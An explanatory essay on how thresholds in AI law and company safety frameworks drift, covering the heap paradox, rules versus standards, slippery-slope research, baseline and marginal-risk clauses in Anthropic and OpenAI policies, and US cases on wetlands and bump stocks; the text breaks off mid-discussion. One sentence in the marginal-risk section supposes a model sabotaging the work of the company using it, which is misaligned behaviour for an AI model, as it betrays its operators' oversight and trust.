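# How Thresholds in AI Law and Company Safety Policies Drift: Vague Terms, Compute Limits and Designs That Hold

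## Vague terms, fixed lines and the ways a threshold can drift

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence usually reserve their heavier duties, such as safety testing or incident reporting, for systems above a threshold. Drafters define the threshold with a number, or with a phrase such as "frontier model", "general-purpose model" or "autonomy". The most common numerical measure in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts by default as posing "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties.

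Definitional drift occurs when the cases a threshold covers change over time without a matching change in the reason for having it. It comes partly from words like "frontier", which have no natural boundary, and partly from numbers like 10²⁵, which stand in for something much harder to measure.

### The paradox of the heap

The Greek philosopher Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the puzzle at the root of this. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. So no number of grains makes a heap, which is absurd. Philosophers call it the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap, and it works just as well on "frontier model", a label for the most advanced general-purpose models that each statute and company defines in its own way:

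1. A model that took one operation to train is not a frontier model.
2. If a model that took *n* operations is not a frontier model, then neither is a model that took *n* + 1.
3. Therefore no model is a frontier model, however many operations its training took.

Let F(*n*) mean that a model that took *n* operations is a frontier model. The argument has two premises, that ¬F(1) and that, for every *n*, if ¬F(*n*) then ¬F(*n* + 1). It follows that ¬F(*n*) for every *n*. The same reasoning works in reverse. If we start with a model that is clearly a frontier model and remove one operation at a time, we conclude that the one-operation model is a frontier model too.

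The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The values must form a series along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring values must differ only slightly, and the word must be true at one end and false at the other. Compute meets the first condition only roughly, because data and training methods also affect how advanced a model is, so the argument has to hold those fixed. The argument persuades mainly through its one-step premise, which expresses what philosophers call tolerance, the idea that a difference that small cannot matter. Yet anyone who rejects the premise seems to accept that some exact number of operations falls short of the frontier and that one more operation reaches it.

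The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates borderline cases, which fall between the clear ones, into two sorts. A relative borderline case is unclear only until someone uses a better method. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. An absolute borderline case is one that no method can settle. If a secretive developer's model may have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, that is a relative case, because the computing logs would settle it. A model slightly behind the leaders may be an absolute borderline case of "frontier", because someone could have every test score and still not know whether the term applies.

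The borderline zone has no sharp edge either. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can point to the moment when it begins. Philosophers call this "higher-order" vagueness, and some, including Crispin Wright, think it is an illusion. If it is real, adding a middle tier for doubtful models, a popular idea in drafting laws, replaces one hard-to-draw boundary with two.

### Three answers, and what they leave to the lawmaker

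Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find, so the one-step premise is false at one hidden point. On Williamson's account, the boundary depends on the whole pattern of how speakers are disposed to use the word, and no one can survey that pattern. Many find epistemicism hard to believe because it explains one mystery with another. For lawmakers, it means that no amount of research into the meaning of "frontier" will yield a number, so drafters who write 10²⁵ into a statute have to defend that number as a decision.

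Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine and Rosanna Keefe, hold that a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. In borderline cases the acceptable ways disagree, so the sentence is neither true nor false. Oddly, "there is a cut-off somewhere" is then true, although it isn't true of any particular number that it is the cut-off. On this view, a lawmaker who sets a threshold is choosing one acceptable way of making the word precise, and may choose any number within the borderline zone. A lawmaker who chooses a number that covers models nobody would call "frontier" is redefining the word.

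Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 to 1. In one standard version, a conditional falls short of full truth by the amount that its "then" part is less true than its "if" part. Suppose the truth of "this is not a frontier model" falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 10²⁶ steps. Each conditional linking one step to the next is then true to degree 1 − 10⁻²⁶. Each seems true when considered alone, but the losses add up to a false conclusion. Critics ask where such numbers could come from. The theory does capture what is uncomfortable about a single line, which puts a full duty on one developer and none on a nearly identical one. It favours duties that increase in stages, though someone still has to set the stages.

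In *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, Silk argues that the choice between these theories matters less than legal philosophers have tended to assume. Scott Soames had argued that epistemicism cannot explain why lawmakers use vague words on purpose, to leave hard cases to later judges. In his example, a judge must decide whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a skateboard. The judge should allow the skateboard if the ban is meant to reduce pollution, but not if it is meant to reduce overcrowding and accidents. Soames thought that a hidden boundary would force the same verdict in both cases. Silk replies that the lawmakers' purpose may help fix where the boundary lies, so an epistemicist judge has reason to consult it too.

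For drafting, that seems right. On all three theories, the word "frontier" doesn't supply a usable number, so the number has to be justified some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with "child". Nobody can make the word literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. People can't judge such a stipulation as true or false, so they judge whether it is simple, close to existing usage and fruitful. In law, "fruitful" mostly means that the line serves its purpose.

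The sorites paradox also does not prove that a threshold will drift. Asgeirsson points out in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that any slippery-slope argument resting on sorites reasoning alone has the same flaw as that reasoning. The credible versions depend on evidence about what people are likely to do once they have accepted a given step.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

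Lawyers and engineers often call any unclear text "vague", but ambiguity and vagueness are different faults with different remedies. A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. "Child", for example, can mean someone's offspring of any age or a young person, and a speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which ordinary meaning they intended. "Child" in the sense of "young person" is still vague, because no statement of intent will reveal the day on which childhood ends. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity. The distinction is useful in drafting because a drafter can fix an ambiguous clause by choosing a reading but has to stipulate a line to fix a vague one.

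Open texture is a further problem, and it affects even terms that are perfectly clear today. Lawyers know the phrase from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In 1958 he argued that a ban on vehicles in a park has a core of plain cases, like ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, like bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A drafter can foresee most of these doubtful cases. Friedrich Waismann, from whom Hart took the idea of open texture, was concerned with cases no drafter can foresee. In a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann observes that people define gold only by contrast with other metals, because that is enough for present needs, and that there are always further directions in which nobody has defined it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, complains that a generation of law professors has used "open texture" as a synonym for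 vagueness, and partly blames Hart, who wrote of "vagueness or 'open texture'" as if the two might be the same.

Even a numerical threshold has open texture. "Training compute" is clear enough when one long run on collected data produces one model, but much less so when developers train a model on text generated by another model, because the term does not specify whether to count the operations used to generate that text. Careful drafting cannot rule out such surprises, so a threshold that is meant to last needs someone with the authority to deal with them later.

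Sometimes a rule's words are clear but applying them gives the wrong outcome. Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but hardly anyone thinks the ban should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. Schauer disagrees, arguing that language carries meaning apart from purpose. He thinks the truck is a troubling example because the word "vehicle" covers it, whereas a bed of poppies would be no trouble because it isn't a vehicle.

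### Rules, standards and the parts of a threshold

A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on careless driving is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. A rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's is set afterwards, when an official applies it. Rules therefore tend to cover too much and too little at once. A limit of 65 miles per hour catches a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road but misses a reckless one doing 60 in fog. The trade-off looks much the same for AI. *From Principles to Rules (2024)*, which compares the two approaches for frontier models, argues that rules give more legal certainty and are easier to check, but lead to box-ticking and to firms looking for loopholes. Broad principles leave firms room to devise better safety measures, but they cost more to enforce, and some firms will do too little under them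 while others do too much.

Replacing a number with a standard does not remove the heap paradox. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that abstract terms such as "reasonable care" are not vague, because judges must work out a theory of what care requires, and that theory then draws any line that is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* replies that driving on bald tyres is careless, yet no sensible theory of careless driving could distinguish between two tyres that differ by a single molecule of rubber.

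The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, whose argument Asgeirsson reports, imagines a row of otherwise identical defendants whom the state must prosecute "within a reasonable time". Somewhere along the row, a court will try one defendant and release the next, though their delays differ by only a day. Endicott still does not conclude that law should be as precise as possible, because a precise line that no longer serves the law's purpose is also arbitrary.

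*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold, the precise kind of line, as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a set value and places those who exceed it under more scrutiny. It thus has a quantity, a level and a consequence. In American banking law, the quantity is a bank's consolidated assets, the level is $250 billion, and the consequence is closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Changing any of these parts alters what the threshold does. A change in how people count the quantity is the easiest to miss because the written level stays the same.

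Bommasani and colleagues concede that thresholds are imperfect, since most risks vary continuously and a threshold divides them at a single point. A deeper problem is that compute measures risk only indirectly. It is a loose proxy for capability (what a model can do), which is itself a loose proxy for risk (the harm that may result). Developers find ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, and they increasingly spend compute when a model is answering rather than during training, which a training count leaves out. Risk also depends on how a model reaches the public and what people then do with it.

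Laws use compute mostly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public can be measured only after release, when it is too late to impose duties on how the developer chose the training data. Measures closer to actual harm become available later and are often harder to agree on. Companies' own safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards, use capability instead, even though it is harder to measure. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold, if a law has one, may work best as an easily applied first filter for developers who deserve a closer look.

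### Four routes of drift

Reinterpretation can change what a threshold covers even when its text stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an English case, *Garner v Burr* (1951), in which Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down a road behind a tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. Local magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, since iron wheels damage roads whatever they carry.

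Avoidance happens when a regulated party arranges a product, a count or a label so that it falls outside the threshold. This is easiest where firms judge for themselves whether a law applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that left this judgement to the regulated firms, and warn that widespread "null compliance" can defeat such a policy.

A threshold ages when its text and interpretation stay the same but technology changes what they cover. Suppose better methods let developers reach a given ability with a tenth of the compute. A model that would once have needed 10²⁵ FLOP now needs 10²⁴, so a threshold of 10²⁵ no longer covers it, even though it is just as capable.

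Rewriting changes the text openly, and it can remedy the other three kinds of drift. California's legislature has amended its data breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information, in response to evidence of new threats. Those amendments were corrections, because the law's purpose stayed the same and the legislature moved the line to keep up with changed facts. A company that raises a capability threshold just as its newest model is about to cross it may also be correcting a level it has learned was wrong, or it may have another reason.

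The wording of a change therefore does not settle whether it is drift. The test for all four routes is whether the threshold still serves its purpose after the change. The chicken coop ruling passes, at least on the appeal court's view of what the Act was for. The magistrates could have answered that criminal law also has to give fair warning, and that a man towing a coop had none. Schauer argues more generally that a legal system may sensibly accept some bad results to avoid letting every judge or official rewrite a rule to suit its supposed purpose. So even when a threshold fails the test, it may be one that only the legislature should change.

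The test also needs a stated purpose. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to settle the aim before choosing the metric. They suggest headcount or revenue if the aim is to spare start-ups, test results if it is to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, and reach if it is to guard against large-scale disruption. A statute that gives a number but no aim leaves later readers like Soames's judge, who must decide whether a ban covers a skateboard without knowing whether it was meant to prevent fumes or crowds.

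## How a series of small steps moves a line

A legislature that raised a compute threshold a hundredfold in one vote would have to justify the change. Small amendments, exemptions and changes of interpretation could together have the same effect, though hardly anyone would dispute each one. The paradox of the heap doesn't establish how likely this is, but lawyers and psychologists have studied how one small step affects the next.

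Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, sets out the ways small steps can move a line in law. He defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which someone may find appealing, materially raises the chance that other people will later make decision B, which that person opposes. This can happen even if B doesn't follow logically from A and there is a sensible line between them, because the people who decide on B may not draw that line.

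### Why small steps get through

People have little time for policy questions and spend most of it on the big ones. Volokh imagines a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own them, and nobody expects the ban to affect gun rights or crime much. Most voters wouldn't care either way, and many would defer to politicians or groups they usually trust. Those who did object might worry about looking like extremists, and journalists would rather cover something new than the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. All of this helps whoever wants the change most. A revised method for counting training compute would probably attract even less attention, because it is technical and matters mainly to developers close to the limit.

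Precedent works differently because each decision changes the starting point for the next. When a legal rule is vague, a judge can usually draw the line anywhere within a certain zone without much complaint. Volokh suggests that later judges scrutinize a decision that is far from the others but accept one that is close to several precedents. Judges also habitually present their decisions as consistent with earlier ones, so they may persuade themselves that the rule was always this broad.

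Rizzo and Whitman give a numerical example of this process in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. They score cases from 0 (the clearest case against taking some action) to 1 (the clearest case for it). Decision-makers treat two cases as similar if their scores differ by less than 0.1. They take the action in a case that scores 0.95, then in one that scores 0.90 because it is similar, then at 0.85, and so on. Seventeen decisions after the first, they take the action in a case that scores 0.10.

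Each comparison was correct, but the decision-makers wrongly assumed that if one case is similar to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is similar to the third. If they had compared each new case with the original, they would have stopped at 0.85. The line can move in either direction. A regulator that starts by applying "frontier model" to a clear case may gradually extend the term to ordinary models, while one that starts by exempting a model that clearly falls outside the term may gradually exempt nearly everything.

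Exceptions can build up in a similar way. Rizzo and Whitman describe judges who want to show mercy to a sympathetic party but also want a reputation for following precedent. At first only the most soft-hearted judge makes an exception. That gives cover to a slightly less soft-hearted colleague, whose exception gives cover to the next. Eventually most of the judges may think the system makes too many exceptions and still keep making them, because each enjoys being merciful while everyone shares the harm from a weaker rule. An agency that exempts one struggling start-up just above a compute limit could easily end up in the same position.

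A first step can also make the next one cheaper. In an example of Volokh's, a city is considering street cameras:

- 20% of voters want no cameras.
- 20% want cameras, but without face recognition or stored recordings.
- 60% want cameras with both.

Suppose 30% of the people in each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much, and a proposal needs about 55% to pass. The full system would fail with 42% of the vote, while plain cameras would pass with 56%. But once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and 60% vote to add face recognition and storage. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they like least, though nobody's view of surveillance has changed.

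Much of the cost of a compute threshold also comes at the start. Developers have to set up a way of counting operations, and an agency has to hire people who can check the counts. Once they have done this for models above 10²⁶ FLOP, extending the duty to models above 10²⁵ costs less than starting there would have. People who want only the narrow law therefore have some reason to fear that passing it will lead to the broader one.

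### When slope arguments fail

Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely where people are well informed, have settled views and prefer whichever option is closest to their favourite. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want cameras with face recognition. The middle group can vote with the third to install cameras, then with the first to block face recognition. Similarly, a threshold can hold if enough people want it where it is and keep paying attention.

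The survey *Slippery Slope Arguments* recounts a different objection from the legal scholar Eric Lode. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30. The choice of 30 is then a little arbitrary, but that doesn't matter as long as the limit is in the right range, and it gives nobody a reason to accept 60. Similarly, a legislature that can't explain why it set a compute limit at 10²⁶ rather than 1.1 × 10²⁶ may still have an excellent reason to reject 10²⁸.

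Lode's point refutes the claim that the two ends of a series are equivalent, but it doesn't rule out that people will slide from one to the other. *Living on a Slippery Slope* quotes Lode himself as saying that people arguably tend to "assimilate closely related cases" even when they could logically tell them apart.

Rizzo and Whitman give two reasons why people may not refuse the predicted bad decision when it arrives. They call that decision the "danger case", a term they take from Schauer. The people who face it may not be the ones who took the first step, and earlier decisions will have changed both the burdens they face and the arguments they have already accepted. Rizzo and Whitman expect slippage to be more likely when decision-makers disagree about what a rule is for, when its terms are vague, or when nobody has the facts needed to apply it. All three conditions are common in AI policy.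 Some people want a frontier threshold to prevent misuse and others want it to prevent loss of control, and nobody has a settled measure of either danger.

Successive steps in the same direction may have a common cause, in which case they are not a slippery slope. When Congress required Americans to buy health insurance, opponents warned that it might next require them to buy broccoli. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, replied that if both laws passed, the likely explanation would be a shared agenda, not that the first had caused the second. A company that relaxes three safety thresholds in a row may likewise be responding to competition each time, and blocking the first change would then not prevent the others.

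This makes slopes hard to prove from the historical record. Volokh notes that gun confiscation eventually followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. He calls for more case studies, including studies of places where a slope looked likely but did not occur.

### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested parts of this process under controlled conditions. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very blue to very purple, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6% during the task. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants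 about it or paid them to resist it.

The same thing happened with more complex concepts. According to Scientific American, participants judged computer-generated faces that independent raters had rated from unthreatening to very threatening. When threatening faces became rare, participants started to see fairly harmless faces as threats. Other participants judged mock research proposals and began to reject ambiguous ones when unethical ones became rare. Conversely, people's concept of blue narrowed when blue dots became more common.

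For AI, the narrowing may matter more. Powerful models are becoming more common, so an assessor who sees a new one every few weeks may stop calling a model "highly capable" even if it would have alarmed them two years earlier. The widening could also matter if serious incidents became rare and regulators began to treat minor faults as serious.

Rarity doesn't widen a concept in every task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual search, where people look for a target among other items, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They become less willing to call a doubtful item a target, which is the opposite of what happened with the dots.

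Experiments by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, also covered in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, come closer to a regulator's work. Participants decided whether a region should count as an area of "Outstanding Natural Beauty", based on how many wild animal species lived there. Some refused the status, then learned that a region with a similar number of species had received it, and a significant number of them changed their minds. *Slippery Slope Arguments* cautions that moral questions rarely come with numbers that make similarity so easy to see. Compute counts and test scores are such numbers, so the result may apply to AI thresholds better than to most of the ethical debates in which people warn of slippery slopes.

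In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Gino and Bazerman had participants act as auditors who approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. Participants were more likely to approve inflated estimates when the inflation had grown gradually over many rounds than when it appeared suddenly. The result fits the idea that small steps erode a line, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily, because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in four other papers. Gino disputes that finding.

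It is unclear how far the dot experiments apply to institutions. Participants judged one item at a time along a single scale, with two possible answers. A regulator has a written definition, a file of past decisions and staff who may disagree with each other. But staff also leave, and the companies involved gain from a particular answer. The experiments make it plausible that people who judge cases one after another lose track of where they started, but they don't show how fast a regulator would drift. Since warnings did not help in the laboratory, an agency would probably do better to keep its early cases on file and compare new ones with them than to tell its staff to be careful.

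### Choosing what to compare with

The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren sold fake Vermeers that got steadily worse, yet experts kept accepting them. *Slippery Slope Arguments* repeats the philosopher Nelson Goodman's explanation that the experts compared each new picture with a group of "Vermeers" that already included the earlier fakes. Once they removed all the fakes from the group, they could see how bad the later ones were.

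A rule about when to test AI models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer must fully assess the safety of any new model with at least 4 times the effective compute of some earlier model. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The developer has fully assessed its current model and then releases five more, each with 3 times the effective compute of the one before. The table shows what happens under two versions of the rule.

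| New model | Effective compute (current model = 1) | Compared with previous release | Compared with last assessed model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 3× | 3× |
| 2 | 9 | 3× | 9×, assessment due |
| 3 | 27 | 3× | 3× |
| 4 | 81 | 3× | 9×, assessment due |
| 5 | 243 | 3× | 3× |

If each model is compared with the previous release, the developer never has to do an assessment, even though effective compute has risen 243-fold. If each is compared with the last assessed model, the second and fourth models need an assessment.

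More generally, let each model have *g* times the effective compute of the one before, where *g* is greater than 1 but less than 4. After *k* releases, effective compute has grown by a factor of *g*ᵏ. A comparison with the previous release always gives *g*, so it never reaches 4. A comparison with the last assessed model reaches 4 at the first *k* for which *g*ᵏ ≥ 4, which is the fourth release if *g* is 1.5 and the fifteenth if *g* is 1.1. Under this second comparison, a developer can delay the assessment by taking smaller steps, but it can't reach 4 times the effective compute of the last assessed model without a new assessment.

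Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the safer comparison in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It committed to checking whether each model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it showed a gain of 4 times or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The time limit covered improvements that Anthropic could not yet express as compute. A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could also order an assessment at any time.

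The rule still depended on a measurement that Anthropic described as an open research question. A gain of 4 times in effective compute meant an improvement in test performance equal to what the company would expect from training the baseline model with 4 times the compute. Anthropic had to choose the tests, decide how to weight them, and estimate how performance rises with compute. Different choices could produce an estimate of 3.8 or 4.1 for the same model. Anthropic's first policy had also set the time limit at three months. The company extended it to six in October 2024, saying that the shorter interval pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That reason is sensible, and outsiders rarely contest modest technical changes of this kind.

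The right baseline for deciding when to test a model doesn't settle how dangerous the model must be before the company has to strengthen its safeguards. An assessor could test every second model and still conclude each time that it was only slightly more dangerous than the last. Anthropic avoided this problem for weapons by using a fixed baseline. It asked how much more a would-be attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialist training could achieve with the model than with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted that this comparison was hard to make in practice, but the fixed baseline kept newer models from looking safer merely because older ones had made the information easier to get.

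The same policy used a 2023 baseline to decide whether Anthropic needed stronger safeguards, but a moving one to decide whether those safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had to show that attackers were very unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". As other companies' models improve, the same answer from Claude counts as a smaller increase, so the safeguards test could become easier to pass as the rest of the market became more dangerous.

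### Marginal-risk clauses

Some companies also consider what their rivals do when deciding which safeguards to require. They look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available from other models. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

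In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This limits how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but if the other developer weakens its safeguards, OpenAI can lower them further.

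When several companies use each other's models as the baseline for acceptable risk, small increases can compound. Suppose every developer promises to release a model only if it adds no more than 5% to the risk from models already on the market. If each release uses the whole allowance, the risk after fifteen releases is 1.05¹⁵, or about 2.1 times what it was, even though every developer has kept its promise. The same problem arises when a developer compares each new model with its own previous release. Safeguards can weaken faster than this, because one careless developer gives all the others a reason to relax theirs, and none of them then has much reason to restore them first.

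There is a serious case for these clauses. Suppose attackers can choose between two equally capable models, one with excellent safeguards and one with none. They will use the unprotected model, so the safeguards on the other prevent very little harm. Those safeguards may also be expensive for the developer, slow its work and drive away customers. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers fall behind, less responsible ones will take the lead and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. On this view, one company's restraint may leave the total risk unchanged or even increase it.

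That reasoning applies best to misuse, where one model can substitute for another. It is much weaker for the risk that a model will sabotage the work of the company using it, because a rival's unsafe model doesn't make this one less likely to do that. Even for misuse, it shows only that one company can achieve little alone. If both developers in the example have dropped their safeguards, each can truthfully say that restoring its own would prevent little harm, even though restoring both would prevent a great deal.

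The company itself also judges whether a rival's model is comparable and how much risk its own would add. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company that would otherwise have to hold back a model has an incentive to call the added risk small even when it isn't. They still accept that the underlying collective action problem is real.

Anthropic has changed in steps the clause that lets it loosen its own restrictions. Williams and Freund report that the original 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 also allowed it if any rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and thereby created a serious risk. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause. It had previously set demanding requirements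 for future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts with more modest requirements and will adopt some of the stronger ones only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. It has kept the protections already in place.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Some terms in Version 3.0 work against such weakening. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can match them at similar cost. It must also publish regular Risk Reports that estimate overall risk as well as marginal risk. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead with a model, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve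 the report. Readers who compare the overall estimates across reports could notice a large rise even if every marginal estimate was small, but Anthropic produces both sets of estimates itself.

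## How courts and agencies have handled vague statutory terms

A company that writes its own safety policy also decides what the policy means. With a statute, an agency usually applies a disputed term first, people who object can sue, and a judge has to explain the outcome in public. Four American disputes over statutory terms had different outcomes. The meaning of "the waters of the United States" expanded for decades and then narrowed. The definition of "machinegun" did not cover a device with a similar effect. The Department of Energy set horsepower limits for "small electric motor", and the Supreme Court struck down a clause about violent crime after years of trying to interpret it.

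### Half a century of "waters"

The Clean Water Act of 1972 bans people from discharging pollutants, including rock and sand, into "navigable waters" without a permit. Congress defined these as "the waters of the United States" but did not define that phrase further. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers enforce the Act, and by the early 1980s both took the phrase to cover all waters that could affect interstate commerce, plus any "adjacent" wetlands.

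The Supreme Court first considered the phrase in 1985, in *Riverside Bayview*, a case about wetlands that directly bordered a navigable waterway. *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023) recounts that the justices in 1985 doubted people would traditionally call a wetland "waters", but deferred to the Corps because the change from water to solid ground is often gradual. This reasoning is close to the one-step premise of the heap paradox. If there is no obvious place to stop between a lake and dry land, an agency that starts with the lake can justify including the marsh at its edge, and then the damp field beyond it.

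The agencies went further with their 1986 "migratory bird rule", which covered any water that migratory birds used or might use. The Corps later admitted that this meant nearly all waters. In 2001 the Court rejected the rule in a case about isolated ponds in Illinois. Within days the agencies told their staff to read the decision narrowly and to keep using their full authority everywhere else. Lower courts often accepted this narrow reading. One held that a landowner had broken the law by piling soil near a ditch 32 miles from navigable waters.

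The question returned to the Supreme Court in 2006, in *Rapanos v. United States*, but no view won a majority. Four justices would have limited the Act to relatively permanent bodies of water and to wetlands that are practically indistinguishable from them. Four would have accepted the agencies' reading. Justice Anthony Kennedy, on his own, would have covered wetlands with a "significant nexus" to navigable waters, meaning a significant effect on those waters' chemical, physical and biological integrity. The agencies told field staff to look for such a nexus, and the Corps found one between a wetland and a river about 120 miles away.

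This looks only partly like a slippery slope. The agencies had been aiming for the outer limit of Congress's power since the 1970s, so some of the later steps carried out that plan.

Michael and Chantell Sackett bought a small lot near Priest Lake, Idaho, in 2004 and began filling it with dirt and rocks to build a house. The EPA ordered them to restore the site and threatened penalties of more than $40,000 a day. It reasoned that the lot contained wetlands near a tributary across a 30-foot road, and that the tributary fed a creek that flowed into the lake. To show a significant effect on the lake, it grouped the lot with a large wetland complex nearby.

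All nine justices sided with the Sacketts, and five of them adopted a much narrower test. A wetland now counts only if it has a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water, so that it is hard to tell where the water ends and the wetland begins. The difficulty of drawing that line, which had helped the agencies in 1985, thus became a condition they had to meet. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the other four, objected that the new test departed from the statute's text, the Missoula Current reported.

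The new test is vague too. In *How wet must a wetland be to have federal protections?*, Gold used how often wetlands flood as a stand-in for the required connection. Depending on how strictly officials read the ruling, between 17 million acres and nearly all of the 90 million acres of non-tidal wetlands in the 48 contiguous states could lack federal protection.

The definition of "waters of the United States" now varies by state. According to EPA's *About Waters of the United States*, the agencies apply a 2023 rule in 24 states and, because of lawsuits, the rules from before 2015 in the other 26, both adjusted for *Sackett*. In March 2025 they announced that "continuous surface connection" means touching. That November they proposed a new definition, which officials said would be the "final word". Seven months later, E&E News's *EPA heads back to the drafting board on WOTUS rule* reported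 that they were already revising it. In September 2026 they asked for more comments, which the Associated Press's *EPA seeks more public comments as it struggles to devise water rule* (2026) called highly unusual.

One option in the September notice, EPA's *Updated Definition of “Waters of the United States”* (2026), would treat a stream as "relatively permanent" only if it ordinarily had water every day of the year, apart from a single regular dry period of up to 30 consecutive days. A stream that dries up for 30 days each August would therefore qualify with 335 days of water, while a stream with two regular ten-day dry periods would not, even though it has water for 345 days. Extraordinary events such as drought wouldn't count against a stream, so officials would still have to decide which dry spells were unusual. Commenters on the earlier proposal had warned that a day count might require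 daily monitoring to tell a stream that flows for 289 days from one that flows for 290. Comments on the new option were due October 9, according to Murray's *WOTUS Fatigue?* (2026), and the agencies have not yet issued a final rule.

Congress has never changed the phrase, so every change in its meaning has come from reinterpretation. Whether those changes count as drift depends on which of the Act's purposes they are judged against. Congress wanted cleaner water, which supports a broad reading, but also wanted to preserve the states' primary responsibility for land and water, which supports a narrow one.

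### A machinegun and its trigger

Congress defined machineguns far more precisely. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, a machinegun is a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". With a semiautomatic rifle, the shooter has to release the trigger and engage it again for each shot.

A bump stock lets a semiautomatic rifle fire much faster. It replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest slide back and forth. Recoil pushes the rifle back, away from the shooter's finger, and the trigger resets. The shooter's other hand pushes the rifle forward, the trigger bumps into the finger, and the rifle fires again. The rate of fire can approach that of some machineguns.

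The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) concluded more than ten times that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machinegun. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks to fire hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Members of Congress introduced bills to ban the devices, but none became law. ATF then changed its interpretation in a 2018 rule, which defined the statute's phrase "single function of the trigger" as "a single pull of the trigger and analogous motions". Owners who did not destroy or surrender their bump stocks within 90 days risked prosecution. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that ATF had no authority to impose one and that only legislation would work.

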